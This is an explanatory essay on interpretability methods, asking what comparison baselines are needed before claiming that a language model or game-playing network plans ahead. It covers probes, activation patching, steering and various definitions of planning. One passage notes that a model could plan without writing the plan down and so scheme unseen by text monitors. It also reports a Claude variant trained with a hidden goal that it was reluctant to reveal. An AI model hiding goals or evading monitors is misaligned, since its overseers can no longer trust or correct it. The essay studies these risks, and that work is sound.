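# What baseline is needed before claiming that a neural network is planning

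## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Some of that text looks planned, such as a rhyme or a program whose early lines set up later ones. Researchers who study how these networks work internally want to know whether the network determines something about a later step before reaching it, and then uses it. They have asked the same about networks that play chess and networks that solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Several groups now report planning, but the strength of their evidence depends on what they compared their results with.

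The standard example is a rhyming couplet. Asked to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) considers two ways the model could have produced this line, and the finished couplet is consistent with both. The model may have picked "rabbit" before it wrote any of the second line, and then written the line to end on it. Or it may have improvised, writing "His hunger was like a starving" without having picked an ending, and choosing "rabbit" only at the last word because it rhymes and makes sense.

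Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected the model to improvise its rhymes, and changed their minds after examining its internal workings. The rhymes alone could not have shown whether the model was planning. A system can handle rhythm and rhyme well enough with little capacity for planning, according to *What's the plan?* (2026), a comparison of planning across language models, and earlier poetry generators managed with fairly simple tools.

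### How a language model produces text

The model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or special characters such as the one that ends a line. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. "Rabbit" comes at the end of a handful of these rounds. The procedure has no separate drafting stage, but it doesn't prevent the network from holding something like a draft internally.

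Today's language models are nearly all transformers, a design that keeps a separate running computation for each token. The place of a token in the text is its position. At each position the model starts from a list of numbers that stands for the token, and it passes the list up through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The list as it stands after one particular layer, at one particular position, is a hidden state. It often runs to thousands of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

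$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and the other two terms are what the layer's two parts contribute. Many papers call this running total the residual stream.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward part) processes each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. At the current position, each head computes weights that add up to one across all positions so far, including the current one. The head then gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the current hidden state. A head at the end of the first line could put nearly all its weight on "it" and bring over information about how that line sounds. Information passes between parts of the network across layers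 and positions only through hidden states, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. After the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which yields the next-token probabilities (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula).

The model's computation can be pictured as a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Information moves up and to the right, never to the left, so the output at any position depends only on the tokens up to and including it. When the model is about to begin the second line of the couplet, the grid ends at the line-break token, and no hidden states exist yet for the second line. If the model has already chosen "rabbit", that choice must be stored in the hidden states of the prompt, including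 the line break, and later positions must retrieve it through attention. But the model can also attend directly to "grab it" at the end of the first line when it produces the last word, so it doesn't need to store a rhyme in advance.

### Reading hidden states and changing them

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one chosen piece of information from hidden states. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had language models complete the second lines of 1,200 couplets and saved the hidden states. They trained probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the word that would end the second line, using the state at a single position such as the line break, and kept the other 200 for testing. Each probe only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each word, adds a constant to each score and turns the scores into probabilities. If a probe does well on the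 test couplets, the hidden state contains information that predicts the rhyme word. The language model may not use that information, because a hidden state can retain results of earlier processing that no later computation uses.

Activation patching gets at use. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, say a couplet whose first line ends in "fright" and another whose first line ends in a different sound, and saves the hidden states from the other couplet. Then she runs the "fright" couplet again, overwrites one hidden state with its counterpart from the other couplet, and lets the computation carry on from there. If the second line now tends to end on the other sound, the information at that layer and position was affecting the output. Barez and colleagues express the effect as a difference,

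$$M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

where $M$ is some score of the output, such as how strongly the model favours the expected answer. Probes and patches can disagree badly. In most of the models that Ma and Rui tested, patching the line break changed almost nothing, and this held even for large models in which a probe read the rhyme there with ease.

Steering also changes a hidden state, but by adding to it instead of replacing it. The researcher takes a direction $v$, which is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, and computes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets how much of $v$ is added. A common way to find $v$ is to average the hidden states over inputs that lead to one behaviour and subtract the average over inputs that lead to the opposite behaviour. For example, comparing prompts that a chat model refuses with prompts that it answers gives a direction that makes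 the model more or less likely to refuse, depending on the sign of $\alpha$.

A feature is an interpretable direction in the hidden states, associated with a concept such as rabbits or the end of a line of verse. Researchers look for directions rather than individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. To find features, they usually train an auxiliary network that re-describes the model's activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the activity it receives, while a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature, which a person or another language model labels after looking at the passages that activate it most. Lindsey and colleagues worked with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a replacement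 model that only approximates the original. "The rabbit feature" is therefore shorthand for a direction that an auxiliary network found and that a person or language model judged, from sample texts, to be about rabbits.

### Why a readable future is not yet a plan

Even if a probe reads "rabbit" at the line break, that alone would not show that the model is planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object that most earlier work on language models relied on roughly this kind of evidence, looking for signs of a goal but not for any reasoning towards it. They give two small examples of how this approach goes wrong.

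Suppose a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on its hidden states could probably predict the token five or ten places ahead. Yet the model needs only the last number and the rule "add two" at each step, so it can produce the series without preparing any later tokens. A model that prints the same token forever is an even clearer example. The probe detects the regularity of the sequence, and would do so in any network that follows the sequence competently.

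The other example is harder to dismiss. A model completing the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent Austin while it is processing "Texas", and may fail to say "Austin" later if that representation is deleted. The early representation then causes the later word, unlike in the even-number example. But the model can predict the intervening word "is" without knowing which city will follow, so the Austin representation probably has no part in producing it. In the couplet, the words "was like a starving" lead naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". If a representation of "rabbit" at the line break caused the model to write those words, it affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Whether "planning" requires this effect on the earlier words is partly a matter of definition.

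### Three rival explanations

A hidden state can contain information about a later step without any planning, sometimes because the input makes that step predictable. If the first line of a couplet mentions a carrot and ends with "grab it", few rhymes fit, and a reader has a fair chance of guessing "rabbit". A probe has the same chance if the hidden state merely holds a copy of the line's last words. Ma and Rui raise this concern about their own probes. If the line break attends strongly to the rhyme word, its hidden state will contain the rhyme whether or not the model uses it later.

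Another possibility is that the probe computes the rhyme itself. A probe with enough capacity can learn to extract "grab it" from the hidden state and compute the rhyme from it, which the language model may not have done by that point. In an extreme case that Barez and colleagues cite, a sufficiently complex mapping could match a chosen causal account to an untrained, randomly initialised network.

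Newer tools run the same risk less obviously. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together, one to turn a hidden state into a written description and the other to turn the description back into a hidden state. In an example from Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a couplet, and the description was that it was planning to end on "rabbit". The describing model wrote that description, so it could be wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tested how trustworthy such descriptions are, using a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The describing model normally starts from Claude's guesses about what a network might be thinking. When the researchers started it from entirely implausible statements instead,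 the pair could still reconstruct hidden states almost as accurately as usual, even though 99.3% of the statements the describing model produced were implausible. An accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the description is true.

The remaining rival explanation is that the feature serves the present step. When a model is partway through a weather report, representing the topic helps it predict the next word, and the same representation helps again when "rain" comes up ten words later. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use the term breadcrumbs for features that the model computes for the current position and that happen to be useful at later ones. They contrast this with pre-caching, in which the model computes something that is of no use now but will be later. Training could in principle produce pre-caching, because errors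 at later positions also adjust what the network computes at earlier ones. Patching cannot by itself distinguish breadcrumbs from pre-caching. Overwriting the topic representation may well change the later word, because the later position uses that representation, but this doesn't show whether the network learned to compute it for that purpose.

Each rival explanation requires a baseline, which here has the stricter meaning of a comparison case where the claimed planning is absent but the rival explanation still operates. Chance is seldom good enough. A probe on the even-number model would do far better than random guessing, but so would a predictor that sees only the printed numbers and no hidden states. If that predictor does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence of planning. Rival explanations can also operate together in a single experiment. A text-only predictor accounts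 for futures that can be predicted from the input, but it doesn't show whether the model computed a feature that passes the test for use at the present step.

The answer matters beyond poetry because developers who watch AI systems for misbehaviour rely partly on what the systems write, including the step-by-step reasoning that many models produce before an answer. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme (work towards a secret goal) without alerting anyone who monitors the text. Anthropic's researchers have studied a variant of Claude trained to have a hidden goal of appeasing biases in reward models, the auxiliary models that score a language model's outputs during training. The variant was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked directly, but the researchers found features for it inside the model. Such features are useful to an auditor,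 but they don't show whether the model was choosing its intermediate steps to reach the goal, which the auditor would need to know before deciding how far to trust the visible text. An experiment with a weak baseline could seriously mislead the auditor, who might take a representation that merely reflects the prompt as evidence of a concealed plan.

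## Deciding which claim is being made

Someone who reports that a network plans may be making any of four claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before it. For the couplet about the carrot, they are:

1. Presence: a hidden state at the line break contains information about the word that will end the second line.
2. Forward planning: that information causes the model to write the word.
3. Backward planning: the same information also changes the words in between, so that they lead to the rhyme.
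4. Search: the model generates several possible continuations, evaluates them and chooses one.

Published definitions of planning fall at different points on this scale, and some papers use the same term for different claims.

AI research also uses "planning" for the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave language models 1,040 questions about such problems and found that the scores fitted two separate abilities better than one. Increasing model size or the length of written reasoning improved judgments of which actions are possible and what they do, but hardly improved judgments of which states are reachable. These scores measure what a model can solve, sometimes by writing out the steps. *What's the plan?* calls planning explicit when the plan is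 in the model's output and implicit when it is in the hidden activations. The four claims concern only implicit planning.

### From presence to cause

Some researchers treat presence as enough. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), two language models wrote out series of random samples, and the researchers measured how much of the variation in later tokens the models' internal representations could account for ($R^2$, where 1 means perfect prediction). They took any positive value as a sign of planning. As the context grew, $R^2$ rose to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and towards 1.0 for a Qwen model. But a longer context can also make a series easier to continue from the text alone, as with the even numbers, and the researchers attribute part of the rise to "a converging process".

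Ma and Rui use a more cautious term, "planning-compatible representation". A hidden state qualifies if a probe can decode the upcoming rhyme word from it "substantially better" than from the states at other positions. This comparison rules out information that the model carries equally at every position, but not a copy of the first line's last word stored at the line break.

*What's the plan?* defines forward planning as "the creation of planning representations at earlier positions", and these must "encode properties of goal token(s) at later positions". Despite the name, this definition also requires only that the representations be present, not that they affect the goal token.

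Hanna and Ameisen use "forward planning" for the stronger, causal claim. Given an input of $n$ tokens, their Condition 1 requires the model to have a representation that "causes it to output the specific token or concept" it has planned, and that token or concept must appear at position $n+k$, with $k>1$. Requiring $k>1$ excludes the next token, which any language model must represent before writing it. In one of their tests, models continued a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced those hidden states with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models wrote the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, so most of the information the probe used probably did not cause the output.

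Ma and Rui also define a causal term, "causally active planning site", for a layer and position where replacing the hidden state with one from a run with a different rhyme "substantially redirects output toward that rhyme".

For a network that plays Sokoban, the thing to predict is a series of moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as "a sequence of future actions". A network causally represents its plan if it meets two conditions. The first is prediction: a simple model $m$, such as a linear probe, must be able to extract the actions with sufficient accuracy,

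$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{on average for } k > t$$

where $z_t$ is the network's internal state now, $s_k$ is a possible future state of the puzzle and $a_k$ is the action the network will take there. The second condition is causality. Changing $z_t$ must change the actions in such a way that the formula still holds, so that the network does whatever the probe now reads. An agent that retrieved a stored list of moves and followed it would meet both conditions, which is why the definition belongs with forward planning even though it covers every step on the way.

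### Shaping the steps in between

Hanna and Ameisen reserve "latent planning" for models that also meet their Condition 2, under which the same representation "causes it to output a context that licenses said token or concept". A context licenses a word when it prepares for that word, as "was like a starving" does for "rabbit". One of the animal stories continued with a "small, curious fox", but many animals are small and curious, so those words did little to prepare for "fox" in particular.

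*What's the plan?* defines backward planning as using planning representations "for generating intermediate tokens" before the goal appears. Planning is successful when the representations "causally implicate the generation of goal tokens" and the intermediate tokens "increase the likelihood of goal token(s)". This is close to what Hanna and Ameisen require for full planning. The difference is that *What's the plan?* requires an increase in likelihood, which is a matter of degree and fairly easy to measure, while Hanna and Ameisen require licensing, which they acknowledge is hard to quantify.

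Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wanted criteria that a largely automatic procedure could apply to one feature at a time. Suppose the model is about to write token $y_n$, and the question is whether it is already preparing a later token $y_m$. Their first criterion is future-token encoding. Multiplying a feature's direction $W_l[f]$ by the model's output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the feature meets the criterion if $y_m$ is among the $K$ highest. The second is precursor influence. For some $\alpha>0$, the researchers subtract $\alpha W_l[f]$ from the hidden state at an earlier position and let the model write on from there. The feature meets the criterion if this has three effects:

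- the next token $y_n$ changes;
- at least one of the tokens between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes;
- $y_m$ disappears from the output.

The model is planning if a single feature meets both criteria. If $y_m$ already appears in the prompt, or the altered model writes nonsense, the verdict is "can't say".

Precursor influence is weaker than licensing in one respect, because any change to the words in between satisfies it, whether or not the original words prepared for $y_m$. A feature can also meet the future-token encoding criterion by accident. Nainani and colleagues found features that passed both tests even though only one of their ten highest-scoring tokens appeared later in the text and the other nine seemed unrelated to the task.

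The definition used by Nainani and colleagues is also stricter than the others in another respect. Hanna and Ameisen count the early representation of Austin in the sentence about Texas as forward planning without backward planning. Under the procedure of Nainani and colleagues, the same case would be improvisation, because the feature affects the final word but none of the earlier ones. Two groups could therefore agree on every measurement and still reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is planning.

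### Comparing several futures

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban agent that had learned by trial and error. Earlier work on such agents had tied planning to an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. This agent had no such component, so the researchers used a definition that requires an agent to predict consequences but allows any means of doing so. To count as planning under this definition, an agent must form plans, "evaluate plans by predicting their consequences", and "be influenced by these plans when acting".

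An agent that forms plans meets the definition of presence, and one that is influenced by its plans meets the definition of causation. If the later moves in a plan also determine the present move, the agent is using look-ahead, the board-game counterpart of backward planning. Evaluating plans goes further than any of the language-model definitions require. It is still not search, because an agent could form one plan, notice that it fails and repair it without ever comparing two plans.

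Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish representing a plan from searching for one. They define search as "generating multiple possible partial or complete plans", predicting how each would turn out and choosing the one that scores best. They report strong evidence that their network causally represents a plan, and conclude with low confidence that it doesn't search. By Bush and colleagues' standard, a network that refines a single plan by checking where it leads would still be planning.

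To show search, a researcher would need evidence that the model worked out where each candidate ending would lead and chose between them on that basis. At the line break of the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku had active features for both "rabbit" and "habit". Finding two candidates in a hidden state proves little about search, because a language model has many candidates available whenever it computes next-token probabilities.

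### Whether training produced it for later use

None of the four claims establishes whether the network learned the computation for later positions (pre-caching) or for the present one (breadcrumbs). For example, a model might work out a sum early on, write some polite filler and then give the answer. If the early computation causes the answer and doesn't help produce the filler, it is forward planning and pre-caching, but not backward planning.

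A model can also plan backward without pre-caching. When completing "Someone who handles financial records is", a model may already represent "accountant" and write "an" because of it. This counts as backward planning because the representation of the noun affects the word before it. But the representation also helps predict the next token, so the model could have learned it without any training pressure from later positions. Evidence that a representation of the future affects the next word therefore strengthens the case for backward planning and, at that position, weakens the case for pre-caching.

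### Hard cases

The accountant example counts as planning under some published definitions but not others. Hanna and Ameisen count it as planning, and *What's the plan?* uses the same choice between "a" and "an" as a sign of backward planning in its question-answering tests. Read literally, the criteria of Nainani and colleagues exclude it because they require a change in some token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and no token comes between "an" and the start of "accountant".

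Another possible objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single word that takes several tokens, so writing "an" is just starting the word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that larger models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" to fit a number they have not yet written, as in "there is 1 dog left", and that a model is much less likely to treat that phrase as one word.

The reply is weaker for fixed phrases. A feature for "night" was already active before Qwen-3 14B ended a line with "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such a feature in plain prose, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". The model added the preposition and article needed before the noun, which technically meets Condition 2. But "in the night" is a stock phrase, and the model may simply have retrieved it whole. The evidence would be more convincing if the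 same feature also led the model to prepare for "night" in wordings it was unlikely to have seen. Hanna and Ameisen present these features only as possible signs of planning over short distances.

A memorised poem raises the same difficulty over a longer stretch. A model reciting a well-known verse may represent the last word of a line from the start, and suppressing that representation may throw it off the poem altogether. Both the last word and the words before it would then change, so the representation could pass the test of precursor influence even though the model was only reciting the poem from memory. To avoid this, Hanna and Ameisen had a language model write new first lines for their couplets. Replacing the goal is a sharper test than suppressing it, because a model that composes towards an ending should find different words to lead up to a different ending, which a model that is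 only reciting would not do.

Pattern recognition in chess is harder to classify because a player can arrive at the same move in two ways. A player who has seen a certain rook sacrifice many times may play it at once. If she plays it only because the position looks right, she isn't considering any later move, so she isn't planning by any of these definitions. If the position reminds her of the follow-up, and she sacrifices the rook because of that follow-up, she is looking ahead along one line without searching. A researcher could tell the two apart with a similar position in which one displaced piece spoils the follow-up. A player acting from habit would still sacrifice the rook, unless her habit also depends on where that piece is. Bush and colleagues consider the same alternative explanation when they ask whether their agent's play is just the result of "complex learned heuristics".

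### A strict or a loose use of the word

Hanna and Ameisen argue for a strict definition because a loose one includes far too much, such as the model that prints even numbers. An earlier version of their work, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, calls its definition "stringent". Ordinary usage gives them some support, since someone who decides at noon to serve fish at eight and does nothing about it until then has an intention but hardly a plan.

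The case for using the word "planning" more loosely starts with human speech. *What's the plan?* points out that people plan their words ahead even though their general planning abilities are limited, so a simple, heuristic kind of planning in language models may deserve the name. Strict criteria can also miss planning because of limits in the method used to test for it. The procedure of Nainani and colleagues classified the model's behavior as planning or improvisation on only 24 of 60 programming tasks, and a feature cannot pass any test if the auxiliary network fails to find it.

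The presence of information about a future output is not enough to count as planning, because it requires only that the future be predictable. Forward planning is a real finding about how a network works, but it should be called "forward planning" rather than just "planning". The unqualified term fits best where the goal also changes the steps towards it. Requiring search as well would exclude much of what people do when they plan a sentence.

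Whatever the claim is called, it needs a baseline that fits it. For example, Hanna and Ameisen repeated their interventions on randomly chosen features and found little effect. Their results are therefore unlikely to be what any disturbance would produce, but this control doesn't rule out that the model had stored the whole phrase. The table lists each claim with its main rival explanations and with comparison cases where those explanations still apply.

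| Claim | Published criteria | Rival explanation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Planning-compatible representation (Ma and Rui); forward planning (*What’s the plan?*); future-token encoding (Nainani and colleagues) | The input gives the future away, or the probe works it out | A predictor that sees the same text or board but no hidden states; the same probe on an untrained network |
| Forward planning | Condition 1 (Hanna and Ameisen); causally active planning site (Ma and Rui); causally represented plan (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Any disturbance of that size would change the output | An equally strong change to randomly chosen features or directions |
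| Backward planning | Condition 2 (Hanna and Ameisen); successful planning (*What’s the plan?*); in part, precursor influence (Nainani and colleagues) | The intervention changes the steps in between without making them lead to the goal, or the model recites | Steps produced without the new goal, scored for how well they lead to it; memorised text |
| Search | Search (Taufeeque and colleagues); in part, evaluation of plans (Bush and colleagues) | A learned pattern selects the move, or the network repairs a single plan | Positions that keep the pattern but spoil the follow-up; an agent that only ever revises one plan |
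| Learned for later use | Pre-caching (Wu, Morris and Levine) | The computation helps with the present step | A model whose training prevents later errors from shaping earlier computation |

Even the right kind of baseline can be too weak, as a dispute about ravens shows. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, taught ravens that a stone opened a box of food. They then removed the box, let the birds choose from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects, and returned the box 15 minutes later. The ravens usually took the stone and used it, and they also did well with a delay of 17 hours. All of them picked the useful object on their first trial, which Kabadayi and Osvath took as evidence against mere habit. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the experiment with a learner that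 cannot imagine future events. It stores a value for each response to an object and a separate value for the object itself, so a stone that led to food in training becomes attractive in itself. This learner favoured the useful objects from the start of testing and reproduced the main pattern of results, although it did somewhat worse than the birds on the stone task. When Lind removed the object values, which left a simpler and more familiar model of learning, the simulation failed. If that simpler model had been the only baseline, the ravens would have looked like planners. Lind's result leaves open whether they plan, and two years later Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, wrote that researchers still had no consensus on whether animals plan for specific future situations.

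## Testing whether the future is represented: what a probe must beat

A network computes each hidden state from the text it has processed so far, so a hidden state cannot contain more information about the future than that text does. If a probe decodes "rabbit" at the line break of the carrot couplet, the information it used was already in "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The probe can show at most that the network made this information easier to decode. To show that, it has to outperform predictors that have no access to the network's hidden states.

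### Information and usable information

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Let $X$ be the text so far, $h$ a hidden state computed from it and $Y$ the word that will end the second line. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

$$I(h;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

because a computation can lose information about $Y$ but cannot create any. If the software draws tokens at random, the hidden state cannot contain the results of draws still to come. If it always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), the prompt fixes the whole continuation, and anyone with a copy of the model could find the rhyme by running it.

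In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early transformer language model. They showed that its hidden states contain as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, under the mild assumption that different sentences almost never produce exactly the same hidden states. In principle, the sentence could then be recovered from those states. By this measure, a hidden state that draws on the whole first line contains everything the line reveals about the rhyme, even in an untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would provide insights about language but none about the representation.

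Real probes have limits, and those limits make them informative. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but they are useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting them adds no mutual information, yet afterwards the plans are easy to read. To capture the difference, Xu and colleagues choose a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, as

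$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise (negative log probability) about $Y$ that a predictor in the family can reach when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the same quantity when it sees nothing. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. The claim that a network has worked out something about a later word therefore becomes

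$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y) > I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y)$$

Whether a hidden state provides more usable information about the future than the raw text depends on which family of predictors is allowed. With no limit on the predictors, usable information equals mutual information, and the hidden state cannot provide more than the text. A researcher who reports a probe result should therefore state what kind of probe was used and run the same kind on the raw text.

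Wu and colleagues built this comparison into one of their experiments. They trained small transformers on random numbers $x_n$ and probed for $\sin(10x_n)$. The correlation between the two is below $10^{-20}$, so a linear probe can get practically nothing about the sine from the raw number. The sum of the input and position embeddings, before any layer had run, correlated only with $x_n$, but the hidden state after one layer correlated with the sine, so the network must have computed it. Natural text seldom allows such a clean design, because the words of a prompt nearly always contain some information about what follows.

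### Predictors that see only the text

The simplest baseline always guesses the most common answer. If a fifth of the couplets in a test set end in "night", a probe can be right a fifth of the time without using the hidden state. Beating this baseline shows that the hidden state contains something about the particular couplet, but any information about the prompt would be enough to beat it.

An n-gram model predicts the next token from the last few, using counts from a large collection of text. It can predict tokens that complete stock phrases, such as "York" after "New". This makes it a strong baseline when the target is two tokens away, but a weak one for a rhyme ten words later, because the last few tokens give little information about a word that far ahead.

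A stronger baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the input. For a couplet, the input could be the embedding of the first line's last word, which is the list of numbers representing that word before any layer has processed it. For a board game, it is the board. Bush and colleagues, for example, compared their Sokoban probes with probes trained on the raw observation. Input baselines can be hard to beat. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. For identifying parts of speech, BERT's hidden states provided more information in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on the sentence, BERT's advantage was at most about 12%.

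A probe on the last word cannot rule out that the future text is predictable from the rest of the line. To test that, a researcher can pass the whole prompt through a separate text encoder, a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, and train a probe on those numbers. If this probe does as well as the one on the language model, any competent reader of the prompt could have predicted the future text. The comparison can be too strict, because a large encoder may work out likely rhymes itself. A tie therefore doesn't prove that the language model failed to work them out, but it does mean that the score of the language model's probe isn't evidence that it did.

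Researchers usually subtract the baseline's score from the probe's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this can hide a real contribution. Imagine a hidden state that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Few words are ambiguous, so a probe on this hidden state would score below a probe on the word, and subtraction would give a negative result, although the hidden state contains exactly what the word lacks. Their alternative gives the probe both inputs. With $B$ as the baseline input, $[B;h]$ as the two lists joined together and $\mathbf 0$ as a list of zeros, they compute

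$$\text{Perf}([B;h]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf 0])$$

where Perf is the probe's performance on test data. The difference can change a conclusion. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word embedding fades, while what the network had added lasts much deeper into the network.

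### Untrained networks and random labels

An untrained copy of the network has the same architecture but random weights. Its random layers scramble the words of a prompt without destroying them, so a probe may still identify them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an older language model with two context-sensitive layers. Linear probes for parts of speech were 97.2% accurate on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. They still reached 96.3% on random layers placed on top of ELMo's own word embeddings. A slightly more powerful probe reached 97.1% on the random layers and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer.

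If a probe does clearly better on the trained network than on an untrained copy, the difference comes from training. But in training, a network learns about grammar, topic and sound to help with the present word, and a probe can use all of that to predict later words. The untrained copy can't write couplets, so the endings to predict have to come from the trained model.

Control tasks test the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then defined

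$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. It was barely more accurate on the real task but could memorise much more. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

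For couplets, a researcher could assign each first-line ending a random word in place of its rhyme, so that "grab it" always goes with "lantern", and train the usual probe on these pairs. If the probe does well on new couplets whose endings appeared in training, it can memorize which word goes with each ending, and it could have learned the real rhymes the same way. A researcher can guard against this by testing only on endings that never occurred in training.

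Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising is a legitimate part of knowing a language. They would always use the most accurate probe available. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) assigned each word a random part of speech, its method still reached 74.48%. That result would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. A hidden state that identifies the word does contain them, in a sense, because the word determines the label. Barez and colleagues cautiously interpret low selectivity as a sign that one can't tell what the probe relied on. High selectivity does not rule out the main rival explanation, because a probe that memorises badly can still read the rhyme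 sound from a copy of the prompt.

Another comparison is to run the same probe on text that needs no planning, such as prose in which the target is the word ten places ahead. Ma and Rui include a control on general text. If the probe does equally well on prose and verse, it is probably picking up how predictable text is in general. If it does worse on prose, the target words there may simply be harder to guess, so the researcher should give each kind of text its own text-only predictor and compare the probe's margins over those predictors.

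### Shuffled, swapped and missing contexts

Several controls deliberately break the connection between a prompt and its future. They are easy to confuse because researchers call many of them "shuffled".

| Change | What it destroys | What it preserves | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permute the labels across prompts | The link between each prompt and its own future | The hidden states and how common each label is | Common labels are easy to guess, or test data leaked into training |
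| Shuffle the word order of the prompt | Grammar, and meaning that depends on order | The set of words, and so most of the topic | The words alone give the future away |
| Swap the earlier context with another prompt's | The details of the original context | The last words before the probed position, and the topic if the swap stays within it | The last words, perhaps with the topic, are enough |
| Remove the earlier context | All earlier words, including the topic | The last words | The last words alone are enough |

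Permuting labels is the weakest of these. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, a 2021 study of geographical knowledge in language models, the researchers permuted the labels ten times and averaged the results. For numerical targets they reported the share of the permuted-label error that the real probe removes,

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the permuted task}}$$

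which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than with permuted labels. Hewitt and Liang's random labels follow the word, so a probe can learn them and apply them to new sentences. Permuted labels follow nothing. On unseen prompts the score should fall to about the level of frequency guessing, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the experiment. This is worth checking, but it cannot show whether the prompt gave the future away.

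Shuffling labels within groups is more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how early a state came. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels only among states from the same position. The real probes still beat the shuffled ones by an average AUROC of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), a margin that position alone could not have produced. For couplets, the equivalent would be to shuffle endings only among first lines on the same topic.

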